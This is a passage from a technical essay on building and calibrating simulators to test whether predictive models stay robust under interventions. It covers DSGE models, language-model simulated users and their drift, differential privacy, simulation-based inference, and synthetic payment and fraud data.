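If a model has learned $G$ separately, it can predict under a new rule $\psi'$ by replacing $\pi_\psi$ with $\pi_{\psi'}$ and keeping everything else. A model that has learned only the combined map from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ cannot make this replacement, so its error under the new rule is the gap between the old combined map and the new one.

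This is another example of modularity, but Xu notes that the split is exact only for quantities that the past has already fixed, such as the stock of machinery. Consumption and prices depend on what people expect the rule to be in all future periods, so for them $G$ generally changes with the rule. The builder therefore has to solve the households' and firms' planning problems again under the new policy. If the builder changes the central bank's rule but reuses the households' old decision functions, the simulator will contradict its own theory, even though its code is modular.

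The networks trained on 5,000 periods simulated under the old policy. They predicted next period's variables from the current ones and the coming shocks. On new data from the old policy, their errors, scaled by each variable's spread in the training data, were about 0.004 to 0.08. Xu also trained the same architectures on a "wide" dataset of the same size, which the DSGE model generated with larger shocks and four alternative policies.

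| Policy change | Transformer, old policy only | Transformer, wide data | Linear model, old policy only | Linear model, wide data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher, more persistent public spending | 2.91 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| More generous unemployment benefit | 4.23 | 0.15 | 5.68 | 0.02 |
| Cheaper entry for new firms | 15.1 | 0.30 | 18.9 | 0.03 |
| Central bank reacts more to inflation | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
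| The same, in a 230-variable model of the euro area and the US | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

One of the four alternative policies in the wide data was the policy in the test, as Xu acknowledges. The large improvements in the first three rows therefore show that a structural model can supply examples of a policy nobody has tried and that networks can learn from them, but not that the networks can generalise to a policy missing from their training data. Xu has released a stricter test that withholds one policy, but the paper does not report results for it.

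The table also mixes two sources of error. The first three policies give the networks unfamiliar inputs as well as changed behaviour (cheaper entry, for example, raises the number of firms from about 8.7 to 12.4). The fourth row is a cleaner test of the Lucas critique because that economy stays close to familiar conditions. All five architectures that Xu tested there had errors between 0.19 and 0.21. I would expect such close agreement if they had all learned the old decision rules well and the rules had then changed, though the experiment can't confirm this.

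Rough knowledge of the economy's structure was not enough to keep errors low. Under shocks five times the usual size, a linear approximation to the public-spending economy had an error of about 0.80, while a plain neural network with no economic theory had an error of 0.37.

### A simulated user who becomes someone else

When an intervention changes, a language model simulating a user may also change the user's tastes, which stay fixed for the households in a DSGE model. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two health-coaching chatbots, each talking to a simulated 30-year-old man. One chatbot discusses exercise in technical terms, and the simulated user starts to sound like a serious athlete. The other keeps to generalities, and its user seems less active. If the second user is more satisfied, we can't tell whether the second chatbot is better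 or its user is easier to please.

The formal argument fits the cooking app well. In a real experiment that sets exposure to $x$, average watching is

$$\int E[Y\mid x,u]\,p(u)\,du,$$

because setting the exposure doesn't alter who the users are. A language model receives the exposure as part of its prompt, and it has learned from data in which people with high exposure tend to like cooking. Its average is therefore

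$$\int E[Y\mid x,u]\,p(u\mid x)\,du.$$

The only difference is that $p(u\mid x)$ replaces $p(u)$, so changing $x$ also changes the distribution of users, which an intervention should not do. Raising exposure from 0 to 2 should increase watching by 2. A language model that had learned the app's logs perfectly would predict an increase of 3, because it would also simulate a user whose interest is 1 higher. Lin and colleagues prove that the apparent effect is always the sum of the true effect and a *selection bias* from the change of user.

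If a researcher used this language model to simulate the random feed for a test set, the observational predictor would score 1.5 and the causal predictor 2, as they did on the training data. The researcher would conclude that the observational predictor is robust, but with real users it would score 2.5 and the causal predictor would still score 2.

Nobody can read off the hidden traits of a simulated user, so Lin and colleagues look for *user drift* indirectly. They ask the user about something that the treatment can't affect in a real person but that depends on the same hidden traits, such as race or citizenship. This is a *negative control outcome*, an idea from epidemiology. If the answers differ between treatments, the users differ. The measure is the total variation distance,

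$$\tfrac12\sum_z\big|\,p(z\mid \text{treatment 1})-p(z\mid \text{treatment 0})\,\big|,$$

which is 0 if the answers have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap.

They tested six language models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4. In the survey experiment, they defined each simulated person only by an age and a sex taken from a real respondent. The person read one of two leading statements about immigration and then rated how high a priority reducing illegal immigration should be. In two further experiments, a recommender chatbot was instructed to be positive or negative about a book or a film while discussing it with the simulated person. The person then rated how likely they were to read or watch it. For most models, they ran 30 trials with each of 100 personas. They asked the control questions in separate branches of each conversation, so the answers couldn't influence one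 another.

The control answers shifted substantially between treatments for most models in all three experiments. The main exceptions were GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B, whose answers shifted very little in the film discussions. Lin and colleagues suggest that these two models, the smallest and oldest, are worse at inferring a person from context. If so, more capable language models may be less suitable as experimental subjects.

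Some controls are less clear-cut than race. The survey's controls included political ideology and views on terrorism, and a leading statement about border security could plausibly influence a real person's answers to both. In the book experiment, one control was whether the person had heard of the book before, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the treatment itself may affect answers to this kind of targeted question.

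Their remedy is to add detail to the persona. After the treatment, they ask the simulated user for further traits, choose one set of answers at random from the pooled treatments, add it to the persona for both treatments, and start again. In the cooking app, this would mean including the person's interest in the persona, so that the exposure no longer carries information about it.

Each round added two traits, up to 26 in all. In the survey, the first few, such as region, income, education and marital status, increased the drift for several models. Religion tended to reduce it, and questions aimed at the topic reduced it further before it levelled off. The estimated treatment effects also changed in the early rounds and then settled. In the book and film experiments, the drift fell clearly for many models but barely changed for others, mainly GPT-OSS-20B.

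These results are good evidence that richer personas reduce drift, but weaker evidence that the final estimates are right. No matching experiment was run with real people, so the remaining bias is unknown. Adding traits also created a new problem in some cases by changing the make-up of the simulated population.

In a follow-up, *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a weakness in the remedy. They changed a simulated user's appetite for risk and checked whether unrelated choices, such as the colour of a phone case, also changed. They did the same with other pairs of traits, in 477 artificial decision problems where the correct effect was zero. They counted a problem as a failure if the choice probabilities changed by more than 0.15.

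Between 0% and 3.6% of the problems failed, depending on the model, when the persona included a definite preference, such as muted colours. The range rose to between 37.7% and 76.3% when the persona included a statement that the user had no preference. Many real people don't care about the colour of a phone case, so a researcher can't simply give every persona a strong opinion.

The failures also affected the main result of an experiment. In simulated investment decisions, irrelevant colour labels on the funds' brochures shifted the estimated effect of risk appetite by 25.5 percentage points. The models' answers correctly indicated that the user had no colour preference, so asking the simulated user is not a sufficient check. Ren and colleagues cut the drift by 72% to 88% by blocking the model's attention to the risk description while it evaluated the options, but this also weakened the effect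 of risk appetite on choices it should influence.

### Selecting on an outcome

A researcher who wants data on heavy viewers could pick out everyone who watched 3 units more than average. This only filters the existing data and changes no equation, so it is not an intervention.

Filtering for people who watch a given amount also selects for the causes of their watching. In the cooking simulator, people who watch 3 units above average have a mean interest of 1, a mean exposure of 1.5 and a mean noise term of 0.5. If the app had shown these same people an average number of cooking videos, they would have watched a mean of 1.5 units above average. A simulator given the instruction "this user watches 3" would still produce 3, whatever the app showed.

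*Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a common way of building simulated users for chatbots has this flaw. Researchers collect conversations between real users and an existing chatbot. An automatic annotator reads each complete conversation and attaches a label, such as "ends up frustrated". A language model then learns to produce the user's messages given the label. To test a new chatbot, a researcher gives the simulated user a label and has it talk to the chatbot.

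But the label partly reflects what the old chatbot did. If the user ended up frustrated because the old chatbot's answers were useless, the simulated user will get frustrated with a new chatbot even when it answers perfectly. Tennenholtz and colleagues call this *look-ahead bias* because information from the end of the conversation affects its beginning.

Their smallest example is a shopping assistant that recommends one of two items. Customers buy the good item 80% of the time and the bad one 20%. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half of its conversations ended in a purchase. A new assistant always recommends the good item, so it should succeed 80% of the time. However, the simulator draws the label "buys" or "leaves" at the old 50% rate and then makes the customer act accordingly. The new assistant therefore also scores 50%, and the simulation does not show its improvement.

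Their first theorem covers conversations of any length. Let $m_t$ be the user's message at turn $t$, $r_t$ the chatbot's reply, $h_{t-1}$ everything before that turn and $z$ the label, with $P_b$ for probabilities under the old chatbot. The simulator generates a conversation $c$ too often or too rarely by the factor

$$\frac{P_{\text{sim}}(c)}{P(c)}=E_{z\sim P(z\mid c)}\left[\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{P_b(z\mid h_{t-1},m_t)}{P_b(z\mid h_{t-1},m_t,r_t)}\right].$$

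Each fraction is the probability of the label just before the chatbot's reply divided by its probability just after. If replies don't influence the label, every fraction is 1 and there is no bias. In the shopping example, the fraction for a purchase after the good recommendation is $0.5/0.8=0.625$, and $0.625\times 80\%$ gives the wrong answer of 50%.

The second theorem is about variance. In principle, a researcher could correct the simulated conversations by giving each a weight: the true probability of the user's messages, given the label and the new chatbot, divided by the simulator's probability. The weight is a product with one ratio per turn. If the variance of each ratio is at least $\eta$, the variance of the weight after $T$ turns is at least

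$$(1+\eta)^T-1.$$

In one of the paper's examples, $\eta$ is 0.125 at the first turn. If it stayed at that value, the bound would be about 1 after six turns and 2.25 after ten. A few conversations would then dominate any corrected average.

A new chatbot that differs only in ways unrelated to the label leaves every ratio at 1, so Tennenholtz and colleagues go too far when they say that any new chatbot guarantees a positive $\eta$. For the chatbots they tried, the variance of the weight did grow, from 0.24 at two turns to 5.14 at five. They estimated the ratios with classifiers trained on real shopping conversations.

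They also compared simulated conversations with real ones from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs.

| Source of the user's messages | Turns | Refines the request step by step | Makes highly detailed requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 4.31 | 48.4% | 11.5% |
| Trained without labels | 3.55 | 32.3% | 11.3% |
| Trained with a summary of the whole conversation | 7.37 | 28.7% | 24.5% |
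| Prompted with the summary and a length limit | 4.45 | 19.5% | 38.2% |
| Trained with a state updated each turn | 4.78 | 30.2% | 21.1% |

Giving the simulated user the summary made conversations much longer and doubled the share with highly detailed requests, apparently because the simulated user tried to fit everything in the summary into the conversation. Adding a length limit corrected the length but did not fix anything else, including the share of highly detailed requests.

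The last row shows one of the proposed remedies, which the paper says resolves these distortions. It resolves the distortion in length, but on the other two measures it is only slightly better than the method it replaces. The simulator without labels also refines its requests too rarely. Since it has no label to look ahead with, at least part of the shortfall in refinements must have another cause.

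The simplest remedy is to use only traits that were fixed before the conversation, such as age or the original goal. This works if the recorded traits really predate the conversation. The paper's "cognitive profiles" come from an annotator that reads the whole conversation, so a trait such as an urgent tone may partly reflect how the chatbot behaved.

A second remedy replaces the label with a state, such as the user's mood, that the simulator updates at each turn from the conversation so far. The researcher then can't dictate how the conversation ends. A third keeps the label but also gives the simulator a description of the chatbot it is talking to, so that it can learn what the label means for different chatbots. This relies on the simulator generalising to descriptions it has never seen.

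Combining the second and third worked best with unfamiliar chatbots. Real customers wrote 11.7 words per message to a very terse shopping assistant that was not in the training data. The standard simulator wrote 25.4 words, and the combined version wrote 11.8.

For stress tests, Tennenholtz and colleagues suggest fixing the user's starting mood and a rule for how it changes, such as low patience with misunderstandings. They tried this on four shopping assistants. With the label "ends frustrated", 75% to 78% of simulated users became frustrated with each assistant, so the test barely distinguished between them. With the low-patience rule, 38.6% became frustrated with a dry, long-winded expert and 9.8% with a sympathetic listener.

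### Checks before calling a dataset interventional

For a simulator made of equations, the first check is to run it twice with the same seed, with and without the intervention, and compare every variable that the intervention should not affect. This takes minutes. If the company randomises exposure, each user's interest must be identical in both runs to the last digit. The second check is to regress watching on exposure and interest in each dataset. In the cooking simulator, both coefficients should be 1, with a residual variance of 1. If users respond to the rule with $\lambda=0.5$, the regression will show the coefficient of exposure dropping to 0.75 when the company halves the weight of interest.

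A language model has no interest column to inspect, so detecting unintended changes requires negative controls. These need a baseline, because the total variation distance is above zero by chance even when nothing has changed. With 30 answers per treatment to a yes/no question that splits evenly, the distance averages about 0.10 by chance. Running the same treatment twice and measuring the distance between the two runs gives the right baseline.

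A simulator that ignores the treatment can also be stable. Ren and colleagues therefore require both that at most 5% of the unrelated choices change and that the intended effect keep at least 90% of its original size.

For each variable that steers the simulated user, the builder should check by hand when its value first becomes known. A variable that depends on the system's later behaviour is an outcome, even if the file lists it as a user trait. As a backup, the builder can swap in a much better and a much worse system. If the simulated user reacts to both in the same way, its reactions were probably fixed in advance.

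None of these checks can establish how real people will respond to a new rule, but the builder can include the response in the simulator as a parameter and report where the conclusion changes. For the halved weight of interest, it changes at $\lambda=0.3$. If the simulated people plan ahead, the builder needs to solve their decision rules again for every policy in the test set. A dataset selected on an outcome may still be useful, but its documentation should call it a conditional sample.

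## Calibrating a simulator to private data

The numbers in the cooking simulator are invented. Before the researcher can use it to test a model of the real app, someone has to set its means, variances and coefficients so that its output resembles the company's records. This is called *calibration*, and it is difficult when the person who needs the simulator can't see the records. Even a simulator that reproduces the records perfectly can respond wrongly to an intervention.

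### Three standards of match

The easiest standard to meet is that each simulated variable, such as exposures or minutes watched, has the right distribution. A stricter standard is that the a relationships between variables, and the sequence of each person's records over time, match those in the real data. The strictest is that when someone changes an equation, the simulator's output changes as the real system's would.

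Suppose the real app follows our three equations. Exposure then has variance 2, watching has variance 6, and their covariance is 3. One candidate simulator draws the two columns independently with the right variances, so each column's histogram matches the real one, but exposure and watching are unrelated. Another candidate is the rival from the second section, $Y := 1.5X$ plus noise of variance 1.5, with no interest variable. Under this rival, watching has variance $1.5^2\cdot 2+1.5=6$ and its covariance with exposure is $1.5\cdot 2=3$. All the variables are normal with mean 0, so the two variances and the covariance determine the joint distribution of exposure and watching, and the rival's logs have the same distribution as the real ones.

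Now set everyone's exposure to 3. In the real app, $Y=3+U+N_Y$, which averages 3. In the rival, watching averages 4.5.

| Simulator | Single columns match | Joint distribution matches | Mean watching at exposure 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent columns | yes | no | 0 |
| Rival without interest | yes | yes | 4.5 |
| Real app | yes | yes | 3 |

Longer histories do not rule out a rival simulator that has no interest variable, even if each person keeps the same interest for many weeks and the noise is fresh every week. The rival can draw each entry from its distribution given everything recorded so far. This method can generate any joint distribution, so the rival can match the logs perfectly.

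If the app sets exposure to 3 every week, real watching averages 3 every week. In the rival simulator it averages 4.5 in the first week, 4.88 in the second and 5.47 in the tenth, rising towards 6. This is the user drift described in the previous section, and it grows with every week of high exposure even though the simulator fits the logs exactly. The rival is much more accurate for a one-off change. After ten ordinary weeks, the history gives a close estimate of the person's interest, and an extra unit of exposure adds 1.05 units of watching in the rival, compared with 1 in reality.

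### What a company can release

For the cooking app, a company could release just the two variances and the covariance. A researcher who knew that the distribution was normal would learn as much from these as from the full logs, but could not rule out the rival with either. The company could settle the question by also releasing mean watching in a group whose exposure it had set at random. Aggregates from an experiment are therefore much more useful for this purpose than further detail about ordinary operation.

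The company could also fit the researcher's simulator to its own records and return the parameters. This suits complicated simulators, but the estimates depend on the simulator's equations. If the code has no variable for interest, the company will return an effect of 1.5, and nothing in the fit will look wrong.

Neither kind of release is automatically private. If a company publishes total watching for 1,000 users, and later for the same group without one of them, anyone can subtract. *Differential privacy* limits what such comparisons can reveal. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one entry and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

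$$P(M(D)\in S)\le e^{\epsilon}\,P(M(D')\in S)+\delta.$$

Adding or removing one entry can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^\epsilon$, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. A smaller $\epsilon$ means more privacy. The factor is 1.2 at $\epsilon=0.2$ and 2.7 at $\epsilon=1$, but about 22,000 at $\epsilon=10$, where the formal guarantee is very weak.

Procedures get this guarantee by adding noise. To publish how many users watched a cooking video, a company can add noise with a typical size of $1/\epsilon$, which is one user at $\epsilon=1$ and 100 users at $\epsilon=0.01$. The typical size is the same whether the true count is 20 or 2 million, so the noise mostly distorts figures for small groups.

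The strength of a privacy guarantee for behavioural logs depends on what counts as an entry. If an entry is one view and a person has 100 views, a guarantee of $\epsilon=1$ per view can weaken to $\epsilon=100$ for the person. A company that wants to protect people has to treat each person's whole history as one entry.

The noise can go into a synthetic table or into the inputs of a simulator. *Decoupling Identity from Utility* (Ibikunle, Farnan and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from the bank Capital One, favours the simulator for anything that involves agents acting over time. Its example is MoMTSimDP, a simulator of mobile money. MoMTSimDP drives its simulated clients with protected statistics, such as how often clients make transactions and how many transactions the system handles each hour. Once these statistics have been released, researchers can run the simulator as often as they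 like with no further loss of privacy.

The disadvantage is that errors can build up. MoMTSimDP runs for 720 steps, and each client's balance carries over from one step to the next. If noise in the inputs made balances grow 0.1% too fast per step, they would end up about twice as high as they should be. Ibikunle and colleagues also point out that such simulators are checked against single-variable distributions, which does not show whether simulated clients react to a transaction fee as real ones do.

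### Selecting simulator output by private vote

Releasing statistics requires someone to decide in advance which ones matter. Sim-PE, which Lin, Baltrusaitis and colleagues (2025) describe in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 3*, avoids this by letting the private records vote on the simulator's output. It works in rounds:

1. Run the simulator many times with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges.
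2. Let each private record cast one vote, for the simulated record closest to it.
3. Add normally distributed noise to every vote count, subtract a threshold and set negative counts to zero.
4. Draw simulated records in proportion to the noisy counts, so that popular ones appear several times and most of the others disappear.
5. Change the parameters of the chosen records slightly and run the simulator again. A number moves by a small random amount, while a category is redrawn with some probability.
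6. Repeat from the vote, usually with smaller changes each time.

Only the vote uses the private data. Each record has one vote, so adding or removing a record changes one count by 1, and the noise can hide that change. Each additional round reveals a little more. With noise of size $\sigma$ in each round, $T$ rounds give as much privacy as one round with noise of size $\sigma/\sqrt T$, so four rounds need twice as much noise per round to give the same guarantee as one.

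Voting only once on a huge pool of candidates spreads the votes thinly, while every candidate still receives noise. Lin and colleagues tried this with 1.2 million computer-generated faces. A classifier trained on the selected faces to tell men from women was right 61.5% of the time at $\epsilon=1$, no better than always giving the more common answer. Accuracy rose to 80.0% with repeated rounds of voting on a smaller sample.

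The main tests used images and a standard control problem in which a cart has to balance a pole. The image scores measure how accurately a classifier trained on simulated images classifies real ones. The cart score is the share of selected steering rules whose success or failure matched their label.

| Private data | Simulator | Without private data | Stricter privacy | Looser privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
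| Handwritten digits | program that draws text | 11.6% | 89.1% ($\epsilon=1$) | 93.6% ($\epsilon=10$) |
| Photographs of faces | rendered 3D faces | 61.4% | 80.0% ($\epsilon=1$) | 82.5% ($\epsilon=10$) |
| Photographs of faces | cartoon avatars | – | 62.6% ($\epsilon=1$) | 63.2% ($\epsilon=10$) |
| Cart and pole | physics simulator | about 50% | 76% ($\epsilon=1$) | 96% ($\epsilon=8$) |

Strict privacy made results 4.5 points worse for the digits and 20 points worse for the cart. It made almost no difference for the cartoon avatars, because the simulator couldn't produce anything much like the private photographs anyway. The best method that trains a neural network on the private digits reached 94.5% at $\epsilon=1$, so Sim-PE isn't the most accurate option for images. Its advantage here is that it returns simulator settings.

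The cart is the closest of these to a behavioural simulator. Sim-PE recovered steering rules from private records that contained only positions, speeds and angles. But the private data came from the same simulator with the same kind of rule, so the simulator could match it perfectly, which isn't guaranteed for a company's logs.

A small test also used internet traffic records, at $\epsilon=2$. Over 14 rounds, the distance between simulated and private data fell from 0.29 to 0.18 for single columns and from 0.46 to 0.30 for pairs of columns. None of the tests used app logs.

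Sim-PE also would not help choose between the cooking simulator and its rival. Both produce the same pairs of exposure and watching, so both would receive the same votes even without privacy noise.

### From one guessed value to a distribution

If the records can't determine a parameter, the researcher has to guess it or find a way to carry the uncertainty along. Suppose we know the exposure equation but not how strongly interest affects watching:

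$$Y := bX+cU+\text{noise of variance } s^2.$$

Among people with exposure $X$, interest averages $X/2$ and has variance $1/2$. The logs therefore tell us only that

$$b+\tfrac12 c=1.5,\qquad \tfrac12c^2+s^2=1.5.$$

The real app has $c=1$ and the rival has $c=0$, but any $c$ between about −1.7 and 1.7 would fit equally well. Outside that range, the noise variance would have to be negative.

*Improving Generative Methods for Causal Evaluation via Simulation-Based Inference* (Amaranath, Muralikrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proves the general result that if the data identify a treatment's effect, a generator set to the wrong effect can't reproduce the data. With hidden common causes, several settings may reproduce the data equally well.

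Their method, SBICE, replaces the single guess with a distribution. The researcher first states how plausible different parameter values seem in a *prior distribution*. The program draws values from it, simulates a dataset with each, and measures how far that dataset is from the real one. It keeps the values that came close, tries new ones nearby, and repeats this until the distance is below a chosen tolerance. The remaining values approximate the *posterior distribution*, which combines the prior with the evidence in the real data. This approach, called *simulation-based inference*, requires a simulator that can be run but no formula for the probability of the data.

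For the cooking app, suppose the researcher considers every $c$ from 0 to 1.5 equally likely and has no firm view about $b$ and $s^2$. In the posterior, $b$ and $s^2$ depend closely on $c$, but $c$ is as uncertain as before. If the app randomises exposure and keeps its variance at 2, the predictor $1.5X$ has an error of $1.5+c^2$, and the predictor $X$ has an error of $2-c+c^2$. The second is better whenever $c$ exceeds 0.5, which has a posterior probability of two thirds. The researcher can still report this probability, along with the prior it depends on, instead of a conclusion that holds for one guessed value of $c$.

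Amaranath and colleagues measured calibration by training a classifier to tell simulated records from the source data. An AUC closer to 0.5 indicates a better match.

| Source data | Drawn from the prior | Drawn from the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial, linear simulator | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Artificial, nonlinear simulator | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| Artificial, neural-network simulator | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Job training, randomised experiment | 0.967 | 0.956 |
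| Job training, observational records | 0.773 | 0.758 |
| Project STAR, an experiment in schools | 0.939 | 0.929 |

The method worked very well on artificial data but hardly at all on real data. For the real datasets, it adjusted only the treatment effect and assumed that there were no hidden common causes. It also relied on a neural-network simulator that couldn't imitate the records with any parameter values, because its equations were wrong. But the poor match was visible, so a user would know not to trust the posterior.

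A close match also isn't always needed. In another artificial dataset, calibration lowered the AUC from 0.97 to 0.65, but the errors of five of the seven methods evaluated barely changed. The errors of the other two, which were versions of double machine learning, did change.

SBICE has no built-in privacy protection. It compares simulations directly with the source records, so the company would have to run it and decide whether the posterior was safe to publish.

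### Simulated payments

Financial simulators can model a lot without using any individual records. *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (Altman, Blanuša and colleagues, 2023) describes AMLworld, which simulates a small economy of people, companies and banks. Companies pay salaries and buy supplies, people shop and draw pensions, and a few of them earn money from crimes such as smuggling or extortion. The criminals then move that money, sometimes in set patterns, such as a cycle that returns it to the first account, and sometimes by paying their staff. The program tracks illicit money from its source, so it can label exactly which transactions are laundering, whereas a real bank never knows this.

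Altman and colleagues took the distributions that govern these agents from published statistics, without starting from real transactions. The simulated number of transactions per account and mix of cheques, wires and other payments roughly agree with figures from the US Federal Reserve. They also compared the frequency of two laundering patterns with that in a study of 180 million real transactions at an Italian bank. The patterns made up one transaction in 21,440 in the simulation and about one in 21,000 at the bank.

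That agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the simulation's count is complete, while the bank's includes only the laundering that investigators found. Most laundering goes undetected, so a simulation that matches the detected rate probably has too little laundering of these kinds. These checks also cover only totals and single distributions, so they meet only the first standard. Altman and colleagues add that small changes to the parameters can sometimes alter the laundering rate a lot. Anyone who intends a mild intervention therefore needs to measure its actual size.

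Another approach is to train a neural network or statistical model on a real table and have it generate new rows. *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns* (Sajja, 2026) tested four such generators on what fraud investigators look for: bursts of payments, accounts active only briefly, devices shared by many accounts, and simple alarm rules such as "more than three payments in an hour". For each pattern, Sajja divided the distance between real and synthetic data by the distance between two random halves of the real data, so a perfect generator would score about 1.

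On a large set of card payments, the averages ranged from 24.4 to 39.0. On shared devices, in a second dataset, three generators scored between 81.6 and 99.7 (higher is worse), while TabularARGN scored 17.2. These failures were hard to see in the usual tests. A fraud detector trained on CTGAN's rows reached an AUC of 0.798 on real data, compared with 0.903 for one trained on real rows, yet CTGAN was the worst of the four generators on shared devices.

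These ratios make some of the gaps look larger than they are, because two halves of a big dataset hardly differ. The ratio of 99.7 corresponds to a distance of less than half a user per device. The errors for the alarm rules are more serious. The share of fraudulent cards that set off a rule was wrong by 22 to 25 percentage points on average, so a bank that chose its thresholds on such data would get them badly wrong.

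The generators fail because they produce each row independently. Two synthetic accounts can share a device only by chance, and Sajja proves that chance can't produce both devices with hundreds of users and a great many devices with only one. The generators were also almost certain to get the timing of payments wrong, because Sajja left the card number out of the training data and later assigned the synthetic rows to made-up cards at random. The card number was left out because it had too many values for one of the generators.

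A second proof in the same paper, meant to show that independent rows can never produce runs of short gaps between payments, is less convincing. If payments are frequent by day and rare at night, short gaps will follow short gaps even when the rows are independent. In fact, one generator's correlation between successive gaps differed from that of the real data by only about 0.016.

An agent-based simulator can avoid the main problem because its customers persist from one transaction to the next. It can produce a burst of transactions or a fraud ring if somebody has written the rules for one. Those rules are assumptions about how fraudsters behave, whereas the table generators at least started from data on fraudsters.

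### Simulated people

Language models can simulate users without anyone having to write equations. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared 24 such simulators with real people. They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, gave each simulated user the goal of the real one, and had it talk to an assistant. They used another language model to describe how each user behaved, including how the user made requests, reacted to answers and gave background. They then sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each.

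| Users compared with the real ones | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b, trained to imitate users | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.423 | 0.608 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

A lower value means a closer match. The measure is a form of Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of Kullback-Leibler divergence. The published values are too large for the published definitions of both measures, so they have probably been rescaled, and I would rely more on their order and on the comparison with real users than on their sizes. UserLM-8b also has an unfair advantage because its training data overlap with the test.

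Even the best simulators were much further from real users than real users were from each other. Gemini's simulated programmers thanked and greeted the assistant too often and were seldom as terse as real ones. Larger models were not reliably better, but mixing models helped a little. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation reduced the coding figure to 0.226.

Some of the gap may come from the difference in assistants. The simulated users all talked to a recent Qwen model, whereas the real conversations were earlier and with other assistants. People write differently to an assistant that misunderstands them, so a fair comparison would need the same assistant for both groups. Mehri and colleagues also measured behaviour under only one set of conditions. A simulator could close the gap under those conditions and still react wrongly to a new assistant, just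 as the rival does to a new level of exposure.

OmniBehavior, a benchmark presented by Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, is closer to the cooking app. It contains three months of activity by 200 users of Kuaishou, the company behind the KuaiRand logs, across videos, live streams, advertisements, shopping and search. A language model receives a user's profile and history and has to predict what the user does next. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.5, had an overall score of 44.55. On yes/no actions such as liking or sharing a video, most models scored no more than 40% on F1, which combines how many of the predicted actions happened with how many of the actual ones the model predicted. Giving them more than about 32,000 tokens of history didn't reliably help. (All the models in this study and the previous one are from early 2026 or before,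 so current ones may do better.)

The models consistently predicted too many actions, made users too similar to each other, and made them too polite. The excess actions may be the easiest error to correct, since a company could release the true action rates and the researcher could adjust the model's probabilities to match.

The similarity between users is a bigger problem for a robustness test. Suppose a simulator reduces the variance of interest in cooking from 1 to 0.25. The observational predictor becomes $1.2X$, and a random feed with the same variance of exposure raises its error only from 1.2 to 1.3. With the realistic variance of 1, the error rises from 1.5 to 2.5. When users have nearly the same interests, a personalised feed depends little on the differences between them, so removing personalisation raises the error only slightly.

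Chen and colleagues also compared how interests change over time. For each pair of consecutive days, they calculated the share of a user's interest categories that appeared on only one of the two days. This share averaged 0.63 for the Kuaishou users and 0.17 for the simulated people in LoCoMo, an older synthetic dataset. The difference is large, but I don't think it shows how well simulators reproduce changes of interest, because LoCoMo wasn't built to imitate users of a video app and none of the models in the benchmark produced it. What a person watches on Kuaishou also depends on what Kuaishou shows them, so the measure mixes what our simulator treats as changes in $U$ with changes in $X$. A feed that varied what it showed would raise the measure even if nobody's interests had changed.

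### When a stress test can be unrealistic

People usually defend simulators that fall short of these standards by saying that a stress test has a narrower purpose. Altman and colleagues suggest using AMLworld to ask what would happen if there were more laundering or if banking law changed. Ibikunle and colleagues imagine regulators testing financial agents in thousands of artificial crises. Nobody has records of those situations for a simulator to match.

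The defence is sound to the extent that the unrealistic details don't affect the result. If the cooking simulator has no weekends, or measures watching in the wrong units, the observational predictor still does worse than the causal one when the feed becomes random. But the strength of interest does affect the result, since the order of the two predictors reverses at $c=0.5$. A researcher can often find out whether a detail matters by changing it and running the test again.

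How well a detector copes with a fall in laundering can depend on the size of the simulated dataset. AMLworld has one version of its data in which criminals launder often and another in which they launder less often and over a longer period. A detector based on XGBoost, trained on the first version and tested on the second, scored an F1 of zero on the small datasets. On the medium-sized ones it scored 30.3%, slightly better than the 28.2% scored by a detector trained on the second version itself. Running only one of these tests would have led to the wrong general conclusion about whether such detectors still work when laundering becomes less common.

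The simulator also has to include how customers behave under stress. In a bank run, people withdraw money because others are withdrawing theirs, so the simulated customers need a rule for that. Ibikunle and colleagues propose to create a bank run by making transactions more volatile or changing how likely customers are to interact. Without such a rule, more volatility only simulates an unusually busy day.

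*FINESSE* (Farnan, Eng and colleagues, 2026), another simulator from Capital One, simulates card payments, missed repayments and fraud, with hidden customer habits that change over time. The simulated bank changes credit limits and interest rates for randomly chosen customers, which can make them switch habits. Despite these randomised interventions, Farnan and colleagues state that the simulator does not aim to support formal causal inference and that its tasks don't reflect the detailed tasks of any real organisation. Researchers can use it to test whether a forecasting model copes with hidden changes in habits, but not to find out what a higher credit limit would do to real borrowers.

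A stress test is also better at finding a weakness than at ruling one out. A single failure in a plausible setting shows that the model depends on something that could change, but a pass applies only to the settings tested. Even incomplete calibration helps, because it limits which settings are plausible. The cooking logs don't determine $c$, but if the exposure equation is right, they restrict it to between about $-1.7$ and $1.7$. The observational predictor's error under a random feed must then lie between 1.5 and 4.5. A test at $c=3$ would show an error of 10.5, but the researcher could dismiss it because an app with that value of $c$ would have produced different logs.

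## What simulated robustness says about real robustness

Suppose the causal predictor beats the observational one when the simulated feed becomes random, and the company is about to randomise its real feed. The researcher would like to conclude that the causal predictor will do better there too. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The causal predictor has the lower error on the simulated shift.
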